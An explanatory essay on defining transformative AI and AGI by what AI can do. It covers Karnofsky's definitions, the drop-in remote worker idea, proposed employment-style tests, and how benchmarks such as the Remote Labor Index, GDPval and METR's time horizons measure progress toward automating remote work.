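# Defining transformative AI by what it could do: remote workers, automated research and the objections

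## What does it mean to define advanced AI by what it can do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Several AI companies say they intend to build it, and well-informed people disagree about whether it already exists. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

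Other people put the date years or decades ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, reviewed the forecasts. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s, and the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. Estimates from every method have been moving earlier, and the survey predates AI's progress in 2026. But *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* reported that early that year some leading AI executives expected to wait a decade or more.

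Part of the explanation is that these people mean different things by AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test in September. In March, Huang had already declared on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI had been achieved, which Kahn covered in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026). According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which goes viral for a while and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. Someone who reserves the term for a system that could build Nvidia can accept everything Huang said about the technology and still conclude that AGI is a long way off.

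Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sets the bar lower still. He holds that AGI came with the early large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who first took up the term, doesn't apply it to today's systems because they need so much of the internet to learn what they know. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Both men could be right about what the models can do, so people need to state their definitions before anyone can tell which disagreements are real. Definitions don't explain every disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

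A functional definition describes an AI system by the work it can do or the effect it has. It leaves out the system's internal design and its profile of mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory, which some other definitions of AGI score one by one. The difference matters for a model like Astra, which would meet a definition based on mathematical reasoning but not one based on office jobs. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When Has AGI Really Arrived?"), describes as closer to real office work.

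Every functional definition sets an endpoint, the point at which AI counts as having arrived, and the endpoints in common use measure different things. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other endpoints are defined by how much human work AI could take over. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and many forecasters refer to a drop-in remote worker, an AI that an employer could hire, brief and manage like a person who works only through a computer. The rest concern research. Holden Karnofsky's PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") is AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of fast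 copies of a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

### From single feats to whole occupations

Researchers described thinking machines by their uses long before anyone spoke of AGI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted machines that could stand in for any human function in an organization, and discussed them in purely economic terms, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, among other things. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by a group that evaluates AI models, quotes an early definition of AGI under that name, from 1997, which defined it partly by its uses. The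 definition required systems to rival the human brain "in complexity and speed", which describes their internal workings, and also to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking.

Definitions that rest on a single feat have a poor record. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated "to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought a grandmaster program would bring ultra-intelligent machines very near. Machines overtook the best players in the 1990s, but general intelligence did not follow. Engineers had found a way to play chess without the broad intelligence it was thought to require. The same could happen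 with the "coffee test", in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

Nils Nilsson, another of the field's early leaders, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 occupations from an American jobs database. The list includes paralegals, computer programmers, financial examiners, dishwashers, roofers' helpers, home health aides and marriage counselors. Nilsson would measure progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of them. He responded by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of these jobs.

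Nilsson's list of jobs is much wider than the remote-worker endpoint, which excludes every job that needs a body. The phrase "the fraction of these jobs" is ambiguous, since it could mean a fraction of the occupations, of the people who hold them or of the wages they earn. Geographer and retail salesperson each have one entry in his sample, although there are far more salespeople than geographers.

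OpenAI's 2018 charter uses economic value rather than jobs as its measure, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is less exact than it sounds. Sarma and colleagues note that it leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. It also leaves open whether AI has to beat a typical worker or the best one, and at what cost. Economic value also changes over time. What a task is worth depends partly on how scarce the people who can do it are, so once software does it for pennies, its share of what the economy pays for can shrink while the share of work that only people can do grows. If "economically valuable work" means whatever is valuable at the time of judgment, the target may move further away as AI approaches it.

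OpenAI now relies on the definition less. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by the company's chief executive, keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define the term. Shortly before the Astra release, Altman called AGI very vaguely defined and, as 吴 recounts, came close to dismissing it as an irrelevant marketing term. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

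### Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI

Two years before the charter, Karnofsky had started instead from the size of AI's consequences. He was then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gives two definitions. The rough one covers any AI that sets off a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI meets by satisfying any of three conditions.

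One condition is that AI systems can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, without human help, and that this technology eventually gets the main credit for a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky says the systems need only be *able* to work alone. Human scientists might well keep working alongside them, and the two together might be faster.

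Another of Karnofsky's conditions is that AI systems can perform the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. This is more precise than the charter in three ways. It fixes the year, so the target doesn't move as jobs change. It measures "most" by either jobs or wages, which can give different results because the best-paid half of the world's wages goes to far fewer than half of its workers. It also limits cost, so an AI that outperformed lawyers at a hundred times their fees would not count toward Karnofsky's condition, though it would satisfy the charter's wording for legal work.

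The remaining condition is met if surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centered technology becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The conditions on science and on paid work are early versions of the endpoints that people argue about today. AI that can do all of a scientist's job in developing a new technology is close to what Karnofsky later named PASTA, and to Amodei's country of geniuses. AI that can do the majority of paid work is close to the charter's AGI, and the drop-in remote worker is the same idea without the physical jobs. The condition on surveillance and weapons has no later version that is as well known. Karnofsky included it, and kept the concept looser than AGI or superintelligence, because he thought AI might change the world through a few domains while remaining poor at much else. For example, a system that read the scientific literature,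 formed hypotheses and designed experiments could speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it were very bad at other jobs, such as running a hotel.

Karnofsky acknowledges that neither definition strictly implies the other. He says only that AI meeting the detailed one would "quite likely" meet the rough one. The step from "AI could do most jobs" to "AI changes the world as much as industrialization did" is therefore a prediction, and someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second.

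### How large a change is "transformative"?

In Open Philanthropy's experience most people who met Karnofsky's definition took it to mean something much too small. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, puts this down partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that sounds similar and usually refers to a far more modest change. To convey the intended size he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The transition that followed the Industrial Revolution was a much larger change in these measures than any of the other events he compared. Those included the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the later waves of industrialization that people call the second and third industrial revolutions. (He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history.)

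Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make a similar comparison. They list physical health, economic well-being, energy capture and technological empowerment among the trends that changed course with industrialization, and they plot economic output and war-making capacity over about four thousand years. Both rise sharply in the industrial period, even on a logarithmic scale, which flattens large increases. Electricity and the internal combustion engine changed daily life almost everywhere, but in their view neither alone produced a break of that size.

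"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" divides "transformative" into three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. The levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life the change reaches) and extremity (how far it moves things). Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI would reach most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and one sign of it would be a pervasive rise in economic productivity. Radically transformative AI would bring change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

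The scheme is useful, but it leaves "transformative AI" with two meanings. Karnofsky's transformative AI is Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's *radically* transformative AI, and their plain "transformative AI" refers to much less change. Two people can agree that AI will be transformative by 2035 while one expects a change like the one electricity brought and the other expects a break in human history. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also thought that wider use of the AI of their day, in surveillance or drone swarms, might be enough for the narrow level. Sarma and colleagues use the term in Karnofsky's sense, which is also how it is used in the forecasting models they review.

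Another way to pin the size down is to give it a growth rate. Sarma and colleagues write that forecasters often operationalize transformative AI as "a tenfold acceleration in economic growth", or else as the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labor. METR's survey mentions a lower bar for AGI, world output growing at 10% a year, which it traces to Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration would mean about 30%. Compounding makes the two thresholds very different:

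| Yearly growth of world output | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (about the recent rate) | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% (a tenfold acceleration) | 2.6 years | 14 times |

After a decade, an economy that just met the lower threshold would be less than a fifth the size of one that met the higher. Both thresholds are much harder to meet than another economic measure in METR's survey, $100 billion in profits, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output.

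Statisticians can measure a growth rate, but a definition based on one still needs a minimum duration, since one good year after a slump proves little, and some reason to think that AI caused the growth. It also misses part of what Karnofsky wanted to include. A government that used AI surveillance to make its rule permanent could transform a country without increasing its output.

### Judging AI by its effects

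According to LessWrong, a discussion forum whose reference pages cover these terms, AGI and superintelligence refer to capabilities that an AI may have, while transformative AI refers to the effects that it would have on humanity. Nobody can apply a definition based on effects until the effects have come. Under Karnofsky's rough definition, the dispute of September 2026 has a quick answer, which is that transformative AI has not arrived because nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has happened yet. But the definition does not list what a system must be able to do, so it cannot help anyone judge whether Astra, or the model after it, will start such a change.

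The date of the effect is also unclear. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that when Open Philanthropy spoke of a decent chance of transformative AI by 2036, it meant that AI would have more or less "locked in" the impact by then, not necessarily that people would have lived through the change. The important moment would then come before the change is visible, when it is hardest to identify. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by the potential for change because nobody can be certain in advance what a given kind of AI will bring about. This lets people use the term before the change happens, but it also makes every use a forecast, so two people with different forecasts will classify the same system differently.

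Even in hindsight, it may be unclear which technology drove a transformation. Historians have studied the Industrial Revolution for two centuries, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology, even steam power, brought it about. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so together. Yet two of Karnofsky's three conditions depend on which technology was the most significant driver of the change, and the condition on scientists also requires that people widely credit that technology with that role. Only the condition on paid work could be checked at the time, by finding out what AI systems can do and what they cost.

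Karnofsky replies that AI matters because of its effects. Open Philanthropy judged causes by how many people they affect and how deeply, and whether a machine has human-like consciousness or emotions doesn't bear on that. Defining AI by its abilities can also lead people to overestimate or underestimate its effects. Chess programs had an ability that experts considered the core of intellect, yet they changed the world little, while a system that can do research might transform the world despite large gaps in its abilities.

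This seems right as an account of what matters, but it does not provide a test. How much that matters depends on who is using the definition. A foundation choosing in 2016 what to fund over the next twenty years mostly needed to know how high the stakes might be, and a comparison with the Industrial Revolution works well for that. A company deciding this month whether to release a model, or a government deciding when to act, needs something it can observe before the effect occurs. Karnofsky evidently saw a need for a test too, since he offered the detailed definition partly to help people imagine how they would judge whether transformative AI had been developed. In practice, forecasters keep the effect as the reason for concern and use the work or research that AI could do as an earlier proxy that they can check. Whether the proxy leads to the effect depends largely on whether and how people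 use the AI.

### Capability and deployment

A system's capability is what it could do if people used it, and its deployment is what they actually use it for. The electrification of American factories shows that deployment can lag far behind capability. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. At first, owners tended to replace the steam engine with one big electric motor and keep the old building, with its shafts and belts. The large gains came after they redesigned factories around many small motors. In the 1890s, it would have been correct to say both that electricity could already run a factory and that the gains would not appear in productivity figures for twenty years.

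The same thing can happen with AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045, and note that both may be correct. They distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it; when people have built it into widely used products or routines; and when it begins to show in productivity, labor markets or the balance of power between states.

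The gap may not be as long for AI. Software reaches customers almost at once through the cloud, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own adoption. But a hundred million people trying a chatbot is more like factories buying motors than like factories being rebuilt around them. Survey evidence on the length of the gap is weak. The 2023 survey that gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for deployment in one place, but elsewhere they attribute the 69-year difference to how the survey framed its questions, so the difference is not a reliable estimate of how long adoption takes.

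Most endpoints defined by an amount of work are claims about capability, often deliberately. Nilsson first wrote that programs must perform people's jobs but then, as MIRI notes, amended the test to require only the capability to automate them. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did, and counting actual replacements would mix those jobs up with jobs that had been automated. Karnofsky's conditions on science and paid work are also about what AI systems are capable of. A company could therefore reach such an endpoint in its own offices while employment and output elsewhere stayed the same.

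Whether to track AI's capabilities or its economic effects depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues advise basing safety and security measures on capabilities, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it. Labor and education policy can be based on economic effects, because these take longer to arrive and there is more time to observe them.

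## What would an AI have to do to replace a remote worker?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, popularized the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner (2024) was predicting what chatbots would become by 2027. He imagined an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like any new employee, messages colleagues on Slack and uses the company's software. It could also complete a big project alone that would take a person weeks.

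He thought OpenAI's GPT-4 already had the ability to do a decent part of many people's jobs, but that three fixable limits held it back. It had no information about the company, like a smart employee who had just started. It could work for only a few minutes at a time, and it could exchange text but not use a computer. To show how much longer models might work, he converted tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, into human working time. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a few hundred tokens equal a few minutes of thought, 240,000 equal a 40-hour week, and several million equal months of work. GPT-4 could use only hundreds before it became incoherent.

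Calling an AI worker "drop-in" is a separate claim, that the employer would have to change little to use it. An AI that could do everything an accountant does would still not be drop-in if the firm had to reorganize all its records first. Aschenbrenner expected firms to have to do a lot of tedious work redesigning their routines around earlier models, whereas they could put a drop-in worker straight into an existing job. He therefore thought the economic value of AI might jump when such a worker arrived.

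Aschenbrenner is less clear about how many jobs the AI must be able to do. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he writes that AGI will automate "basically all cognitive jobs", by which he means all jobs that people could do remotely. A few paragraphs later, he defines AGI as a system that could fully do his own or his friends' job, the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The second standard covers one occupation, and an unusual one, since programmers can check much of their work by running it. He thought meeting it would be enough, because automated researchers would soon solve any problems that still prevented the automation of other jobs. For someone who doubts that they would, the two standards are different endpoints.

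### What employers expect of a remote worker

Aschenbrenner describes an agent that joins video calls, reads shared documents and uses the firm's existing programs. It learns about the firm by reading the firm's documents, message history and code. It works for weeks, making plans, testing its work and correcting its own errors.

He says much less about asking for help. His agent can message colleagues, but he doesn't say when it should ask them questions. Asking about everything would save the employer no time, but an assistant who never asks may spend two weeks building the wrong thing. Good workers also raise problems nobody asked them about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells AI training data, tests this with 50 simulated tax cases containing 1,789 files. In one case, a woman who has moved out of her condo wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026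 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027, which a competent accountant would have told her without being asked.

Aschenbrenner's comparison with a new hire, who is "quite useful a month in", implies that an AI would have to learn on the job. But his proposed solution is to give the model a lot of text to read, which may not be the same as a month of practice.

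Cost is missing altogether, although Karnofsky's 2016 condition on paid work had already set a limit on it.

### Two proposed tests

Computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks companies announce AGI by quietly lowering the standard for it. To stop them, Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test". The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call center operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

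The test's main advantage is that the judge is free to choose the job. Developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any benchmark with a fixed set of questions, and they can't do that if the judge reveals the job only when the test begins. But Ng doesn't say how many jobs an AI must do, who picks the judges or how many failures it may have. If one call center job is enough, a specialized product might pass. If the AI must satisfy every judge who can think of a job, it may never pass, and neither would any individual person. A few days is also too short to show whether the AI would keep improving over a year.

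Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a longer trial in a July 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann (2025)*. In the "economic Turing test", which he says he didn't invent, an employer contracts an agent for one to three months to do a particular job. The agent passes for that job if the employer decides to hire it and it turns out to be a machine. Mann would repeat the test over a basket of jobs, much as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods. He would say that transformative AI has arrived once AI passes for about 50% of jobs, weighted by money. Lenny's Newsletter, which published the interview, presents this as a test for AGI, although Mann says he avoids that term.

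The threshold resembles Karnofsky's condition on wages, except that Mann doesn't fix the year. He also doesn't say whether the basket includes physical jobs. If it does, and remote jobs account for less than half of all wages, AI could replace every remote worker and still not meet the threshold. He says the exact thresholds don't matter much, and that passing them would mark the start of large changes in output and employment. Like Karnofsky's, his definition of transformative AI combines a capability test with a forecast.

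Mann's test has two advantages. An employer deciding whether to keep someone after three months considers things that are hard to score, such as whether the person asked sensible questions and got better at the job. The employer also considers the contract price, although the test would not reveal whether an AI company was selling the agent's work at a loss. One drawback is that the AI has to be disguised, so an AI that employers would happily pay for might fail only because it was obviously a machine.

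| | Aschenbrenner's worker | Ng's test | Mann's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Calls, messages and the firm's software | Browser, Zoom and other software | Not stated |
| Briefing | Onboarding like a new hire's | A period of training | Not stated |
| Length of work | Weeks | Several days | One to three months |
| Asking when unsure | Can message colleagues | Not stated | Left to the employer |
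| Learning on the job | Implied | From feedback during the test | Left to the employer |
| Cost | Not stated | Not stated | Only the price the employer sees |
| Jobs covered | Almost all remote jobs | Whatever the judge chooses | Half of jobs, weighted by money |

### Three ways to measure progress

Trials like these are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks made up of separate pieces of work. Of these, the Remote Labor Index uses the materials closest to the endpoint. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications, according to *Remote Labor Index*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Professionals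 spent more than 6,000 hours on the projects, about 25 hours per project. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their total value at $144,000, an average of $600.

The AI gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what a paid professional delivered, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the jump to July 2026 and gives the top score as 16.1%, as The Decoder does. Anthropic has updated Fable twice since then, so today's best rate is probably higher.

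The new scores came from better models and a more generous setup. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticized its drafts until it approved them or the money ran out. Even so, the Center says clients would have rejected all three Fable 5 projects it shows as examples. In one, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring. The images looked far better than older models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 had to supply a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was malformed, and the attractive picture beside it came from an image generator rather than from the 3D model.

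These results also allow a rough cost estimate. The Center allowed $150 per project for Fable 5, and fewer than one attempt in six succeeds. If the agent spent the full budget every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with about $600 for a freelancer. The true computing cost is lower, because the Center set the budget so that most attempts would not use it up. But somebody also has to find the good project among the bad ones, and a client can't yet leave that to an AI. An AI judge the Center tested accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. To catch the fake picture, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect it, and current agents are bad at operating that kind of software.

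AI does much better on *GDPval*, a benchmark that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built at OpenAI from the typical work of 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks. One task is to draw a stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor. Graders compare the AI's work with an expert's and choose the better one or declare a tie. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied on 47% of tasks and GPT-5 on 38.8%, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. In updated results, the best model scores roughly 74%, well above the 50% that would mean parity with the experts.

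The most recent version now compares AI models with each other instead of with people. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, compares two models' work on the same task and turns the results into Elo ratings like those of chess players. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866. The reference model's rating is fixed at 1600, so on the usual Elo formula Claude's work would be judged better about 82% of the time. Models from Meta and the Chinese company Kimi were ten points or less behind, within the margin of error. No accountant has a rating, so Claude's score doesn't show whether an employer would prefer it to an accountant.

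The evaluation group METR measures something else, the length of task that AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time *t*:

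*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

The values *a* and *b* come from the agent's results. The "50% time horizon" is the *t* at which the curve passes through one half, where log *t* = *a*/*b*. It describes how hard a task the AI can do, not how long the AI runs. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

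METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks they can do has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Both figures come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

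The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long the human testers really needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

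Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked. This affects the recent trend less, because above half an hour difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes.

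### Why the results look so different

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Freelance projects, many in design and media | Typical tasks from 44 occupations | Mostly software tasks |
| What counts as success | At least as good as the paid professional's version | A grader prefers it to an expert's version, or calls a tie | Usually, passing an automatic check |
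| Result in 2025 | 2.5% | 47% | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) |
| Later result | 15.8% (July 2026) | About 74% | About a working week (November 2026) |

The July models fell far short of completing most of the Remote Labor Index, even though its average project takes a person 25 hours, a length at which METR's figure might lead one to expect success. Project length does not explain the shortfall, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music or trying out a video game, which a skilled person does quickly. Researchers call this jagged capability, meaning that AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that seem no harder. METR's curve relies on longer tasks being harder for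 AI, which holds for its own collection of software tasks but not for remote work in general.

Part of the gap comes from the programs the work requires. Much of the Remote Labor Index involves looking at a screen and manipulating objects on it. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and mathematics, partly because models saw the screen poorly. If that ratio still held, a horizon of one 40-hour week in software would correspond to between 24 minutes and an hour of visual work. The ratio may well have shrunk since. But a remote worker has to use whatever programs the employer uses, so weakness at visual computer use affects many jobs.

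Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, but a patch can pass every test and still be something that no colleague would accept. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead.

The choice of tasks alone can greatly change a score. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists APEX-Agents, a test with multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5%. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, also test finance and law, along with chip design, biology and other fields where they expect AI to earn the most. They picked tasks at the limit of what AI can do, and the best model scores 12%. Both may be good benchmarks for their purposes, but neither score is the share of professional work that AI can do. Nilsson's "fraction of these jobs" had the same problem in 2005, because the fraction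 depends on which jobs are on the list.

Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index for Epoch AI in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks in all three are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even very high scores would not show that AI could do a whole profession. Somebody has already decided what needs doing, collected the files and written the brief, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

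### Is a job more than its tasks?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made an influential version of this objection in June 2025. He had tried using language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his show, and found them passable at each task but unable to improve the way an assistant would. In his view, people are valuable at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practice. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving written notes for the next one, a method that would teach no one to play, however good the notes.

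If he is right, the way benchmarks are designed keeps them from measuring the problem. Every project on the Remote Labor Index starts fresh. METR says its human times reflect people with little context, such as a new hire or a contractor, and that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. So an AI can score 100% without showing that it can do the work of someone in their third year at a firm.

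Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He notes in *From GPT-4 to AGI* that a person who studies a textbook turns short-term memory into lasting skill through practice, and that models had no equivalent. They lost what they had learned from a text once it left their context window. But he was impressed by how much they could learn while the text was in it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had read a grammar and dictionary of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet, and translated it about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Perhaps a model could also learn how a company works by reading.

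The disagreement is therefore about how much of what an experienced worker knows can be written down. A firm can write down its pricing rules, or the fact that a certain client hates phone calls. But a video editor probably can't write down their sense of which ten seconds will hold an audience, at least not well enough for someone else to use. Translation is a favorable case for Aschenbrenner because grammar books are written to make a language explicit, and few jobs have anything like them.

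Memory tools are the practical answer so far. They save notes from earlier sessions and give the relevant ones back to the model later, so a user doesn't have to repeat, for example, that a client dislikes phone calls. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, an essay from the time of GPT-5's release, lists memory and continuous learning among the things AI lacks, but says this is debatable because ChatGPT already has a form of memory. The tools clearly help with facts and preferences. They are a less convincing reply to Patel, because his saxophone students also get saved notes.

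Another reply is that the models keep improving. The highest success rate achieved by an AI agent on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about nine months, and few employees improve that fast. But these general gains come from the AI company's training rather than the employer's corrections, so an agent that misunderstands one firm's customers may still misunderstand them after an upgrade.

The objection is also stronger for some jobs than for others. Mann said in 2025 that, for one software firm's customers, AI was resolving 82% of customer service requests without a person. That work follows written procedures, and each request is short and mostly independent of the last, so Patel's argument gives little reason to think AI couldn't do it. Yet AI can take over most of the tasks in a job without replacing the person who holds it. Mann also described people moving on to the harder cases,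 and said that Anthropic was hiring aggressively even though Claude was writing about 95% of the code.

Companies already sell AI as a colleague. In 2024 Aschenbrenner pointed to Devin, a coding agent, as an early glimpse of the remote worker, while admitting he didn't know how well it worked. Anthropic's Claude Cowork has the idea in its name. The Center for AI Safety tested Cowork with Claude Opus 4.6, and it completed 4.17% of the Remote Labor Index, a record at the time. This is weak evidence about Patel's objection in either direction, because the projects give an agent nothing to remember from one to the next. To test a claim that an AI learns like a colleague, someone would have to give it the same job for several months, correct its mistakes and see whether it made fewer of them than it would have with a good written brief on the first day. (Whether words like "worker" and "colleague"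 lead people to expect too much of software is a separate question.)

### How close was AI by late 2026?

The test closest to a hiring decision comes from Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small research organization and may have higher standards than most employers. But its staff know AI well, so the models are unlikely to have failed because staff didn't know how to use them.

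METR's update suggests that AI models are weak at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard when success is ill-defined or takes months to show. A remote worker's job usually includes both kinds of work.

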